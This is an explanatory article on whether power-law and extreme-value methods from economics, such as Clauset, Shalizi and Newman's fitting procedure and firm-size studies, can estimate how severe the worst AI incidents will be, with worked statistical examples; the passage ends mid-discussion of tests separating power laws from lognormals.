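# Can power-law methods from economics estimate how severe the worst AI incidents will be?

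## What a severity tail is and why economic data are brought in

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm, and recorded harms vary widely in size. The examples in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) run from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to the wrongful death suits of 2025. Insurers and regulators also want to know the likelihood of incidents far worse than any so far. For more than a century, economists have studied quantities in which a few cases dwarf all the others, such as fortunes and the sizes of firms. They often describe the largest values with a formula called a power law. The question is whether that formula, or the numbers economists have obtained with it, can be used to estimate how severe the worst AI incidents will be.

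Unlike wealth, human height has no values far above the typical one. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* puts most adults near 180 cm and gives the Guinness record for the tallest man as 272 cm, about one and a half times as much. For the richest Americans of 2003, it starts the power law at $600 million, already a fortune that almost nobody had. Bill Gates, at the top of the list, had $46 billion, about 77 times that amount.

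In an exponential distribution, each further fixed step (every extra million dollars, say) cuts the remaining chance by the same proportion. A tail is heavy if it eventually falls more slowly than that. Fortunes have a heavy tail, while heights have a thin one. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) describes a consequence of heavy tails that matters for any sum of harms, called the "catastrophe principle". When a heavy-tailed total is unusually large, the likely reason is one enormous value, whereas an unusually large thin-tailed total probably comes from many values that were somewhat above average.

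### Frequency and severity

An expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has proposed a fuller definition of an AI incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines it as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected interests, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. Hazards matter for prevention, but they have not yet caused any harm whose severity could be measured.

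Insurance mathematics splits risk into frequency, which is how often incidents happen, and severity, which is how much harm a single incident does. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk, uses a simple model called the compound Poisson process, in which incidents arrive at random at a steady average rate and each causes a loss of some size. The severity tail is the upper end of the distribution of harm per incident. It gives the chance that an incident, once it happens, causes more than some very large amount of harm.

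Frequency and severity can move in opposite directions. Frequency is hard to interpret without knowing exposure, the amount of use over which incidents could have occurred, such as miles driven or tasks run. Trout and colleagues report indexes of AI incidents and AI usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80%. They warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period. Meanwhile, the largest losses from single incidents appear to be rising, and Trout and colleagues think losses from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) could become heavy-tailed.

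That would be expensive, because insurers hold capital against bad years and need more of it when losses vary more, even if the average loss is the same. If the tail is heavy enough, selling more policies stops helping, since each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

### The power law and its exponent

The basic quantity is the exceedance probability, P(X ≥ x), the chance that the severity X of an incident is at least x. Severity follows a power law, also called a Pareto tail, if above some lower bound x_min

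P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−ζ)

where ζ (zeta) is the tail exponent. A small ζ means a heavy tail. Each tenfold increase in x divides the chance by 10^ζ, and it makes no difference whether the step runs from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion. Newman proves that no other distribution looks the same at every scale in this way. Herein lies the attraction for anyone who worries about catastrophes: if the law holds, moderately large events carry information about enormous ones. It need not hold for small events. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, point out that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, which is why the formula has a lower bound.

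There are two conventions for the exponent, and mixing them up does real damage. Clauset and colleagues write the probability density, p(x), as proportional to x^(−α), and α is the density exponent. Summing the density over everything above x gives the exceedance probability, and this integration lowers the exponent by one:

ζ = α − 1

Economists usually report the tail exponent, ζ. Gabaix's dictionary article *Power laws* uses Robert Axtell's plot of US firm sizes in 1997, which has a density slope of 2.059 and therefore a tail exponent of 1.059. Using 2.059 as the tail exponent would understate the chance of exceeding x by a factor of x / x_min. For a firm 1,000 times larger than the lower bound, x_min, the estimated probability would be 1,000 times too small.

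Even without such mistakes, the result is very sensitive to the exponent. If ζ = 1, a tail event, meaning one above x_min, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being at least 1,000 times as large as x_min. If ζ = 2, the chance is 1 in a million. Clauset and colleagues describe α between 2 and 3 (ζ between 1 and 2) as typical, so this probability varies by a factor of 1,000 across the typical range.

The exponent ζ also determines how much of the total harm comes from the worst events. Newman derives the formula for wealth. In terms of ζ, the top fraction p of the tail accounts for a share of p^(1 − 1/ζ). At ζ = 1.5, the worst 1% of tail events account for 0.01^(1/3) of the harm, or about 22%. At ζ = 1.1, they account for about 66%.

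| Tail exponent ζ | Density exponent α | Chance that a tail event exceeds 1,000 × x_min | Share of harm from the worst 1% of tail events | Mean severity of tail events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | approaches 100% as events accumulate | infinite |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 66% | 11 × x_min |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 22% | 3 × x_min |
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 2 × x_min |

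The mean is infinite whenever ζ is 1 or less (α of 2 or less), and the variance is infinite whenever ζ is 2 or less (α of 3 or less). Every row of the table therefore has an infinite variance. Each incident does a finite amount of harm, and Newman agrees that the average of any actual sample is finite. But someone who collected many fresh samples would mostly get modest averages and occasionally a gigantic one, so the average of one sample is a poor guide to the next.

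In practice, harm has a ceiling, if only because the number of people and the amount of property are limited. The ceiling makes the mean finite, but when ζ is below 1, the mean depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. At ζ = 0.75, a ceiling of a million times x_min gives a mean of about 92 times x_min, and a ceiling of a billion times x_min gives about 530 times x_min. An insurer who wants to charge the expected loss would first have to know the largest possible loss.

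The lognormal, a distribution in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the normal bell curve, is a close alternative to the power law. It is also heavy-tailed, but its tail keeps getting steeper, so each tenfold increase in size reduces the chance of exceeding that size by a larger factor. For a lognormal with a median of 1 whose natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, going from 10 to 100 divides that chance by about 12, going from 100 to 1,000 divides it by about 39, and the next tenfold step divides it by about 134. A power law with ζ = 1.5 would divide it by about 32 every time. The two distributions are hard to tell apart over a limited range, but their estimates differ greatly far beyond the data.

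### A method or a number

One reason to turn to economics is that AI risk assessment lacks agreed methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all recommend that developers assess systemic risks, but largely leave open how. The EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and there is no consensus on which methods qualify. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can list the ways a reactor or an aircraft fails and attach a probability to each, but nobody can write such a list for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended environments.

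A power law relates the size of events to how often they occur, whatever causes them, and researchers have the longest experience with it in economics. Clauset and colleagues trace the practice of fitting a straight line on doubly logarithmic axes to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the nineteenth century. Gabaix gives tail exponents of roughly 1.5 to 3 for incomes and about 1 for firm sizes, and reports that the exponent for wealth is fairly stable across economies. The exponent does not depend on the unit of measurement, so it is the same in dollars and euros. Gabaix writes of a hope for "robust, detail-independent" laws. If the details of an economy matter so little, the same may be true of the details of an AI failure.

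Economics could contribute two things, which are easy to confuse. The first is a method. Researchers would collect AI incidents, measure their severity, and fit the tail as economists fit the tail of firm sizes. The procedure of Clauset and colleagues estimates the tail's lower bound and exponent, tests whether a power law is plausible, and compares it with rivals such as the lognormal. This approach would estimate the exponent from AI incidents alone.

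Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used this procedure on cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The period had only four cyber catastrophes, far too few to fit a power law, so they added more than 150 smaller events, each with at least two victims and less than $1 billion in losses. They ranked all the events by number of victims, weighted to correct for years with more or fewer claims. A power law fit the data plausibly. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times less likely, which puts ζ between about 0.70 and 0.85. They then extrapolated to an event larger than any yet seen, 100 times the size of the largest in the period, and expected one roughly every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

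An analyst with too few AI incidents to estimate an exponent can instead borrow one from other data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues for borrowing in a related problem, the chance that extreme losses strike many customers at once. It finds that AI catastrophes have not caused losses often enough for a direct fit, and concludes that calibration from analogues such as cloud outages "is the only path". Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes "lookalike distributions" for the same reason. In one of Perrier's examples, an AI-driven robot takes over the picking of goods in a warehouse. The analyst starts from the known distribution for ordinary picking machines and mixes in a small probability of extreme failure. The size of that failure follows a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard family for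 excesses over a high threshold, whose shape parameter ξ equals 1/ζ when the tail is heavy. Experts choose the initial values and revise them as AI data arrive. These analogues are much closer to AI than incomes or firm sizes are, but taking an exponent from economic data is the same kind of step.

The whole argument from economic data to the severity of AI incidents rests on five premises:

1. **Severity is a quantity.** There is some measure of harm, such as money or deaths, on which one incident can be 1,000 times as bad as another. Without it the ratio x / x_min has no meaning.
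2. **There are enough large events.** Only the tail observations, the n_tail incidents at or above x_min, inform the exponent. A database with thousands of minor incidents may still hold very few of them.
3. **The record is representative.** The incidents that people report and log have the same spread of severities, at least in the tail, as those that go unrecorded.
4. **The process persists.** Whatever generated past incidents will go on generating future ones with the same tail, although the systems, their uses and the safeguards around them change.
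5. **Failing these, an exponent can be borrowed.** If AI incidents cannot supply an exponent of their own, one from economic data or from some other kind of loss is close enough to use.

Borrowing an exponent from economic data can only make up for a shortage of AI incidents, a skewed record or a changing process. It cannot replace a measure of severity, because the exponent has to apply to some quantity of harm, and it does not supply the frequency of incidents. Suppose that 50 AI incidents a year did at least $1 million of harm, and that a power law held from there upwards. A borrowed exponent of 1 would then imply an incident of $1 billion or more every 20 years on average. An exponent of 1.5 would imply one about every 630 years, and an exponent of 2 would imply one every 20,000 years. Both the rate of 50 a year and the $1 million threshold would have to come from data on AI incidents.

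## How Clauset, Shalizi and Newman fit and test a power law

On doubly logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line. Taking logarithms of the exceedance probability gives

ln P(X ≥ x) = −ζ ln x + constant

so the slope of the line is the tail exponent with a minus sign. Researchers have often reasoned in the other direction and treated a roughly straight plot as evidence of a power law. The trouble is that many other distributions also look straight over the range that data usually cover. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all with a lower bound of 15. All three plots came out roughly straight, although the exponential has a thin tail. The usual measure of how well a line fits, r², does not settle the matter either, because lognormal data can produce a high r² as well.

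Even when data follow a power law, ordinary regression can give a badly wrong slope. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a continuous power law with α = 2.5 (ζ = 1.5) and estimated the exponent in several ways.

| Method | Estimated α, with the error the method reports | Implied ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on a histogram with bins of equal width | 1.39 ± 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Regression on a histogram with bins that widen | 1.19 ± 0.02 | 0.19 |
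| Regression on the exceedance curve, without bins | 2.4869 ± 0.0003 | 1.4869 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 ± 0.02 | 1.50 |

An analyst who trusted the first row would conclude that the mean is infinite, when it is three times x_min. The analyst would also put the chance that a tail event exceeds 1,000 times x_min at about 1 in 15, when it is 1 in 32,000. The estimate is off by 22 times its reported error, so the analyst could not tell from that error how wrong the estimate is. Regression gives every bin equal weight, although the first bins hold thousands of values and the last ones hold a single value each. It also leaves out empty bins, because zero has no logarithm. The far end of an equal-width histogram therefore consists only of bins that happened to contain a value, which flattens the line.

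Regression on the exceedance curve did much better here, but its reported error is still far too small because the regression formula assumes the points are independent, and neighbouring points on the curve share most of their observations. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, had already run a similar experiment on whole-number data with the same exponent. Over 50 runs, the exponent estimates averaged 1.59 and 1.78 for two kinds of histogram regression, and 2.50 for maximum likelihood.

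### Estimating the exponent

Maximum likelihood chooses the exponent under which the observed data would have been most probable. Suppose for now that x_min is known and that n losses lie at or above it. The density of a power law is

p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) · (x / x_min)^(−α)

If the losses are independent, the probability of the whole sample is the product of the densities. Its logarithm is

L = n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

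The peak lies where the derivative with respect to α, which is n/(α − 1) − Σ ln(x_i / x_min), equals zero. Hence

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

The hat marks an estimate. The estimated tail exponent, ζ̂, is one divided by the average of ln(x_i / x_min). Statisticians call this the Hill estimator. A very large loss lowers the estimate, but only through its logarithm, so making one loss ten times larger adds about 2.3 to the sum of the logarithms.

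The standard error of α̂, which is calculated from how sharply the likelihood peaks, is approximately (α̂ − 1)/√n. The relative error of ζ̂ is therefore about 1/√n, or 10% with 100 tail observations and 32% with ten.

In an invented example with x_min = 1, the ten losses are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 50 million dollars. Their logarithms add up to 15.68, so α̂ = 1 + 10/15.68, or about 1.64, with a standard error of 0.20. The tail exponent ζ is 0.64, which implies an infinite mean. Removing the largest loss lowers the sum to 11.77 and raises α̂ to 1.76 ± 0.25 (ζ = 0.76). The mean is still infinite, but the estimated chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion falls by more than half, from 1 in 82 to about 1 in 200.

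Sampling error matters much more. Within two standard errors of the full-sample estimate, ζ ranges from about 0.23 to 1.04, and the chance of a billion-dollar loss falls from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 1,300 as ζ rises. At the upper end, where ζ exceeds 1, the mean is finite.

The simple error formula also understates the uncertainty when there are so few losses. For a fixed x_min, Clauset and colleagues' exact formula gives a standard deviation of 0.25 in the example, where the approximation gave 0.20. They also show that, with x_min fixed, ζ̂ is on average too high by a factor of n/(n − 1), or 11% with ten losses, which makes the tail look thinner than it is.

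Harms counted in whole numbers, such as deaths or customers affected, need a different formula. The exact version must be solved numerically, but replacing x_min with x_min − ½ inside the continuous formula's logarithm is accurate to about 1% when x_min is 6 or more. Using the continuous formula unchanged can give a badly wrong estimate of α. When Clauset and colleagues applied it to whole-number data with a true α of 2.5 and x_min = 1, they got 4.46.

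### Choosing the lower bound

In practice nobody knows x_min. Setting it too low includes losses that do not follow the power law, which biases the estimated exponent, and setting it too high discards good data. In the ten-loss example, raising x_min from 1 to 2 removes only two losses but moves ζ̂ from 0.64 to 0.84.

Clauset and colleagues choose the bound with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the observed distribution and the fitted one:

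D = max |S(x) − P(x)|, over all x ≥ x_min

S(x) is the cumulative distribution of the observed tail, and P(x) is that of the fitted power law. In the ten-loss example, the gap is widest at x = 2. Eight of the ten losses are at least that large, but the fitted law predicts only 64%, so D is about 0.16. The procedure tries each observed value as x_min, fits the exponent to the data from there upwards, computes D, and keeps the x_min with the smallest D. D is large when x_min is too low, because the fit then includes data that don't follow a power law, and it tends to be large when x_min is too high, because small samples fluctuate.

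They tested this method on artificial data that followed a power law above a known bound and an exponential below it. The method recovered the bound well when the tail had about 1,000 or more observations. They measure the uncertainty in x_min with a bootstrap, which means they draw a new sample of the same size at random from the original observations, allowing repeats, and estimate x_min again, about 1,000 times. The estimate can be much less certain on real data. For 203,785 wildfires on US federal land, they put x_min at 6,324 acres, with an uncertainty of 3,487 acres. That left 521 fires in the tail, with an uncertainty of 6,801 fires.

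### Testing whether the power law is plausible

The formulas above return an exponent for any data whatsoever, including data that are nothing like a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore ask whether the distance D is larger than chance would produce if the power law were true. Their test runs as follows:

1. Fit x_min and α to the real data and record D.
2. Build an artificial data set of the same total size. Each value comes from the fitted power law with probability n_tail/n, where n is now the size of the whole data set. Otherwise it is a random pick from the real observations below x_min.
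3. Fit x_min and α to the artificial data from scratch, and record the new D.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets whose D is larger than the real one.

The method is "semiparametric" because the fitted power law generates the tail of each artificial data set, while the real data supply the values below it. Each artificial data set needs its own fit, because a fitted curve lies closer to its own data than the true curve does, and the comparison is fair only if every data set is treated the same way. Goldstein and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had overlooked this and used standard tables meant for a curve fixed in advance, and so rejected power laws too rarely. About 2,500 artificial data sets are enough for a p-value accurate to roughly 0.01.

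Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A low p-value here counts against the theory, rather than for it as many readers will be used to, so a cut-off of 0.1 makes the test harder to pass than the customary 0.05. Henderson and colleagues also used 0.1 for their cyber claims in 2026.

A high p-value is weak evidence for a power law, because a small sample passes the test almost whatever distribution it came from. With ten losses and a fixed lower bound, D would have to reach about 0.3 before p fell to 0.1, so the invented losses, with a D of 0.16, pass easily. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, even exponential data usually passed when there were 100 values or fewer.

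### Comparing the power law with its rivals

The last step is to check whether some other distribution fits as well or better. Clauset and colleagues consider four main rivals for continuous data:

- The exponential.
- The stretched exponential, whose exceedance probability falls as exp(−λx^β). With β below 1, its tail is heavier than an exponential but thinner than any power law.
- The lognormal.
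- The power law with cut-off, with density proportional to x^(−α)e^(−λx). It behaves like a power law up to sizes of around 1/λ and then falls off exponentially.

The comparison uses the likelihood ratio test of the economist Quang Vuong. The analyst fits both distributions to the same tail observations and adds up the differences in log density:

R = Σ [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)]

If p₁ is the power law, a positive R favours it and a negative R favours the rival. But R is a sum of noisy terms, so its sign may be due to chance. Vuong's test compares R with √n·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual differences, and calculates the probability of an R at least this far from zero if neither distribution were really better. This second p-value has a different meaning from the first. A low value indicates that the sign of R is trustworthy, while a high value indicates that the data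 cannot show which candidate is better. The power law with cut-off needs a modified version of the test because it includes the pure power law as the special case λ = 0 and so can never fit worse.

For the ten invented losses, a lognormal fitted above the same lower bound does slightly better than the power law, with R = −0.66. The p-value is about 0.41, so the test is inconclusive. But the chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion is 1 in 82 under the power law and about 1 in 6,000 under the lognormal.

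### What the procedure found in 24 data sets

Clauset and colleagues applied their method to 24 data sets from physics, biology, computing and the social sciences that earlier researchers had thought might follow power laws. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test in 17 of them. After comparing it with rival distributions, they rated the support for the power law in each data set.

| Support for the power law | Data sets | Of these, rejected by the goodness-of-fit test | Examples |
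|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0 | Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate: a good fit, but so are some rivals | 10 | 0 | City populations, blackouts, citations |
| Only with a cut-off | 10 | 4 | Telephone calls, solar flares, earthquakes |
| None | 3 | 3 | Web downloads, a metabolic network, the net worth of the richest Americans |

The lognormal was the hardest alternative to rule out. The test excluded it only for web downloads, where the power law also failed. In five data sets the lognormal fitted significantly better than the power law. Even for word frequencies, the one case rated "good", the comparison was inconclusive (p = 0.69). Clauset and colleagues conclude that no test is likely to distinguish the two over realistic ranges unless the data set is extremely large.

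Two of the cases show that passing the test can be weak evidence for a power law. The data on calls that AT&T customers received in a single day had 102,592 tail observations, and the power law passed with p = 0.63, but both the lognormal and the power law with cut-off fitted significantly better. The data on customers who lost power in United States blackouts between 1984 and 2002 had 59 tail observations. The power law passed with p = 0.62, but these statistics could not rule out even an exponential, so the severity of American blackouts might not be heavy-tailed.

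### Peaks over threshold

Statisticians who work on floods, storms and insurance losses usually take another route, called peaks over threshold. They also pick a high threshold u and discard everything below it, but they model the excess over u and do not assume in advance that the tail is heavy. Under mild conditions, as u rises, the excesses approach the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

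The scale σ depends on the threshold u, and the shape ξ determines the kind of tail. The tail behaves like a power law with ζ = 1/ξ if ξ is positive, is exponential if ξ is zero, and has a largest possible value if ξ is negative. The exact power law is the special case σ = ξu, where u is x_min. With the extra parameter, the fitted tail can be thin or bounded, whereas the Hill estimator always gives a positive ξ.

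A limit theorem is a better reason for choosing a formula than a plot that looks straight. But the theorem describes what happens as the threshold u rises indefinitely, and real data sets have few or no observations above a high enough threshold. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways to choose u and find none entirely satisfactory. Most distributions change gradually from their ordinary range to their tail, so there is often no "correct threshold".

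Their main example uses daily summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. The method of Clauset and colleagues set the threshold at 31.6 mm, which left 167 days. It gave ξ = 0.32 (ζ of about 3.1) and a 100-year rainfall of 146 mm. The 100-year rainfall is roughly the daily total exceeded in one summer per century on average. Fourteen procedures that fit the generalised Pareto distribution or an extension of it gave between 108 and 125 mm. Estimates from the procedures that assume a power-law tail, most of which also use Hill's estimator, ranged from 48 to 348 mm. The methods disagreed even though the record covers 139 summers and should already contain a 100-year event.

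Peaks over threshold does not solve the lognormal problem, but a fitted tail can be useful somewhat beyond the threshold even if its exponent describes no real law. In theory a lognormal has ξ = 0. When Belzile and Davison fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to a million simulated lognormal values above various thresholds, they got ξ of 0.22 to 0.28, which looks like a power law with ζ of roughly 4. Yet even with the threshold at the top 20%, the fitted curve estimated the value exceeded by one observation in 1,000 to within 3%. Using the theoretically correct ξ = 0 would have made the estimate about 50% too low. The fitted curve's accuracy here gives little reason to trust an extrapolation by a factor of 1,000. Fitting the generalised Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood also works less well once ξ reaches 0.5, which is the case for every tail with ζ of 2 or less.

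Insurers have adapted this approach. A common reinsurance contract pays the part of each claim above an agreed amount, which is an excess over a threshold. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, show a set of large marine liability claims whose estimated ξ ranges from 0.8 to 1.1, depending on how many of the largest claims are included. This corresponds to a ζ between 1.25 and about 0.9, so whether the expected claim is finite depends on the choice of threshold. They also describe methods for tails that end at a maximum or bend away from a power law. Annual German flood losses from 1980 to 2013 follow a power law except for the 15 largest, and a truncated power law puts the maximum loss at 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. A pure power law would assign some probability to losses far above that.

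### Criticisms of the procedure

The most distinctive step of the procedure, choosing x_min by the smallest distance, has also attracted the most technical criticism. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, first considered the easiest case, data that follow a power law over their whole range, where the best choice is to keep every observation. The minimum-distance rule kept fewer than three quarters of the observations about a quarter of the time, and fewer than half 8.4% of the time. In large samples this raised the variance of the estimated exponent by about 88%, roughly the same effect as discarding nearly half the data.

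In these simulations, the error added by estimating x_min did not shrink quickly as samples grew. The typical error of the exponent was 33% above the best achievable with 100 observations and 37% above it with 10,000. Clauset and colleagues had acknowledged the added error but neglected it because they expected it to shrink quickly. As a result, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. Intervals meant to miss the true exponent 5% of the time missed it more than 8% of the time.

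An advantage of the rule is that it requires no judgment, so two analysts with the same data get the same answer. In the simple case above, it wastes data but gets the exponent right on average, and Clauset and colleagues had argued that a bound slightly too high does much less damage than one too low. But the rule does not always err on the high side. Drees and colleagues also simulated networks in which a few nodes collect most of the links. The error was only 6.8% above the minimum with settings taken from one real network, but 50% above it with settings taken from Facebook wall posts, because the rule set the bound too low. More recently, *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) reports that bias remains in exponents fitted to networks in this way. Analysts fitting a severity tail should therefore report how the exponent changes with x_min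 rather than rely on one automatic choice.

A more basic objection is that both the likelihood and the artificial data sets in the p-value test assume that observations are independent. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, constructed data that follow a power law exactly in the long run, but in which each value depends on the one before. The test of Clauset and colleagues rejected the power law almost every time. Correlated data contain less information than the same number of independent values, so they stray further from the fitted curve. In one case, 100,000 correlated values contained about as much information as 245 independent ones. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) concludes more generally that a low p-value rejects the power law and independence jointly, without showing which of them is false.

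Gerlach and Altmann propose shuffling the data and then testing random subsets small enough that their members are nearly independent. They tried this on earthquakes, the gaps between uses of the word "the" in *Moby Dick*, word frequencies in *Ulysses* and the links of the Internet, testing the statistical law usually proposed for each. Tests on the full data had rejected all four laws. After the correction, only the law for Internet links was still rejected, though the result for word frequencies was uncertain.

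This correction is fair, but it isn't evidence for a power law, because a smaller sample makes every hypothesis harder to reject. Gerlach and Altmann themselves say that failing to reject a law never confirms it. They also find that correlation makes the estimated exponent look more precise than it is, which matters more for severity estimates. If one faulty AI model harms 500 companies in the same week, the database may record 500 losses that are not independent observations of how bad an incident can be.

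Other critics think that the procedure tests the wrong hypothesis. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, argue that messy real processes can hardly produce an exact power law above a sharp bound, just as objects on Earth do not move as Newton's laws would have them move without friction. They would call a tail a power law if it is regularly varying, meaning that

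P(X ≥ x) = ℓ(x) · x^(−ζ)

where ℓ(x) is a function that changes ever more slowly in relative terms: for any fixed t, the ratio ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows. A logarithm is an example. Some estimators, including Hill's with a suitable choice of threshold, converge to the right ζ for every such distribution. Voitalov and colleagues applied three of them to 115 real networks and counted a network as a power law if all three gave ξ above 0.25 (ζ below 4). By this standard 49% of the undirected networks qualified, whereas earlier work with the exact definition had found power laws to be rare.

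Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that the broader definition cannot be tested. A regularly varying distribution can take any shape up to any given size, so no finite sample can show whether a tail is regularly varying. Clauset and colleagues discussed such tails in their original paper, but preferred to cut away the part of the data that does not follow the law, because what remains has a simple form that an analyst can check. They also acknowledge that the exact form does not always matter. For example, an engineer planning network capacity may only need to know that the tail is heavy.

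The form does matter for estimating the chance of a catastrophe of a given size. The exponent ζ describes the limit as x grows, but the chance of a loss of any particular size also depends on ℓ(x). Suppose that ζ = 1.5, x_min = 1 and ℓ(x) = 1 + ln x. The chance of a loss at least 1,000 times x_min is then about 1 in 4,000. An analyst who knew ζ exactly but assumed a pure power law would estimate about one eighth of that. Real harm has a ceiling, so losses may never get large enough for only the exponent to matter.

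## What the fits show on firm sizes, incomes and wealth

Clauset and colleagues did not test firm sizes or incomes, although economists often assume a power law for both. Their only data on personal fortunes were the net worths of the 400 richest Americans in October 2003, one of three data sets for which they found no support for a power law. Their procedure put the lower bound at $900 million (± $364 million), which left 302 fortunes in the tail, with α = 2.3 (ζ = 1.3). The power law failed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.00) but still fitted significantly better than an exponential or a stretched exponential, and the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.80). These fortunes are heavy-tailed, but none of the formulas describes them well. Evidence for power laws in firm sizes, incomes and wealth therefore has to come from other studies.

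### Firm sizes

The best-known of these studies, Axtell's *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes* (2001), used data on all tax-paying firms in the United States, about 5.5 million in 1997. The Census Bureau had grouped the firms by number of employees into bins, each three times as wide as the one before, and Axtell ran a regression through the logarithms of the bin frequencies. The slope gave a tail exponent of 1.059, with a standard error of 0.054. *Zipf Law and the Firm Size Distribution* (Bottazzi, Pirino and Tamagni, 2014) lists Axtell's other estimates, 0.995 for employees in 1992 and 0.994 for revenue in 1997. Economists call a power law with an exponent of exactly 1 Zipf's law. Under it, if you multiply a size threshold by ten, a tenth as many firms are at or above it.

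Axtell's draft, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (2001), lists the number of firms in each size bin, and adding these up from the largest bin down shows where Zipf's law holds. In 1997, 7,408 firms had at least 1,094 employees, 2,499 had at least 3,281, and 842 had at least 9,842. Each threefold increase in size divided the number of firms by almost exactly three. Among the smallest firms, the number falls more slowly than the law predicts. Going from at least 2 employees to at least 5 divides it by 1.7 instead of 2.5. Among the largest, it falls faster. There were 232 firms with at least 29,525 employees, so Zipf's law predicts about 26 firms at least nine times that size, but there were six. The regression still had an r² of 0.994 despite these deviations at both ends.

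Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in the Federal Reserve working paper *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, used the Census Bureau's confidential records of individual firms, which cover nearly every private non-farm firm with at least one employee, or 4.77 million firms in 1997. They repeated Axtell's regression and got ζ = 1.057, so any disagreement with Axtell's result had to come from the method. Maximum likelihood gave ζ = 0.61 for all firms together. They then raised the lower bound step by step and used Vuong's test to compare the power law with a lognormal cut off at the same bound.

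| Lower bound (employees) | Firms in the tail | Tail exponent ζ | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,750,000 | 0.76 | Lognormal |
| 10 | 1,160,000 | 1.05 | Lognormal |
| 25 | 450,000 | 1.11 | Power law |
| 200 | 43,000 | 1.05 | Power law |
| 300 | 28,000 | 1.02 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 8,100 | 1.01 | Lognormal |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1.23 | Lognormal |

The power law fits better when the lower bound is between 25 and 200 employees, but the lognormal curve is nearly the same there. A lognormal cut off from below approaches a power law as its σ (the standard deviation of the logarithm) grows. With a bound of 200, the fitted σ is 5.28, and the slope of the density on log-log axes steepens by only 0.08 with each tenfold increase in size. The test can detect such small differences because the sample includes so many firms.

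The power law and the lognormal differ greatly for the largest firms. Axtell's table has no firms with more than 797,161 employees, the upper limit of its last occupied bin. With a bound of 10,000 employees, σ is 1.66 and the lognormal bends sharply. The fitted power law then implies about four firms with more than 797,161 employees, and the fitted lognormal implies 0.4.

A lognormal fitted to all firms badly underestimates the share of employment in the largest ones. In 1997, firms with at least 10,000 employees had 24.7% of all employment. In simulations by Kondo and colleagues, the best-fitting lognormal puts that share at 0.2%, and the best-fitting power law puts it at 99.9%. A power law with Axtell's exponent comes closer, at 36.6%. A mixture of the lognormal and the power law fit best in every statistical comparison, yet it puts the share at 93%, almost four times the actual figure,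 because its power-law part has an exponent below 1 and produces a few impossibly large firms.

Kondo and colleagues prefer a distribution in which firm size is the product of a lognormal quantity and a power-law quantity. This distribution puts 15.6% of employment in the largest firms, and its power-law part has a tail exponent of ζ = 1.25 in 1997. The published version, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023), also favours this distribution. Far enough into the tail, the product has the same exponent as its power-law part, so a power law may still describe the extreme tail of firm sizes, though with a larger exponent than Zipf's law.

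### The dispute over the tests

Clauset and colleagues doubted that any test could separate a power law from a lognormal without an extremely large data set. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, are more optimistic. If x follows a power law, ln(x / x_min) follows an exponential distribution, so its standard deviation equals its mean. If x follows a lognormal, the standard deviation is smaller than the mean. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean gives the most powerful unbiased test for choosing between them.

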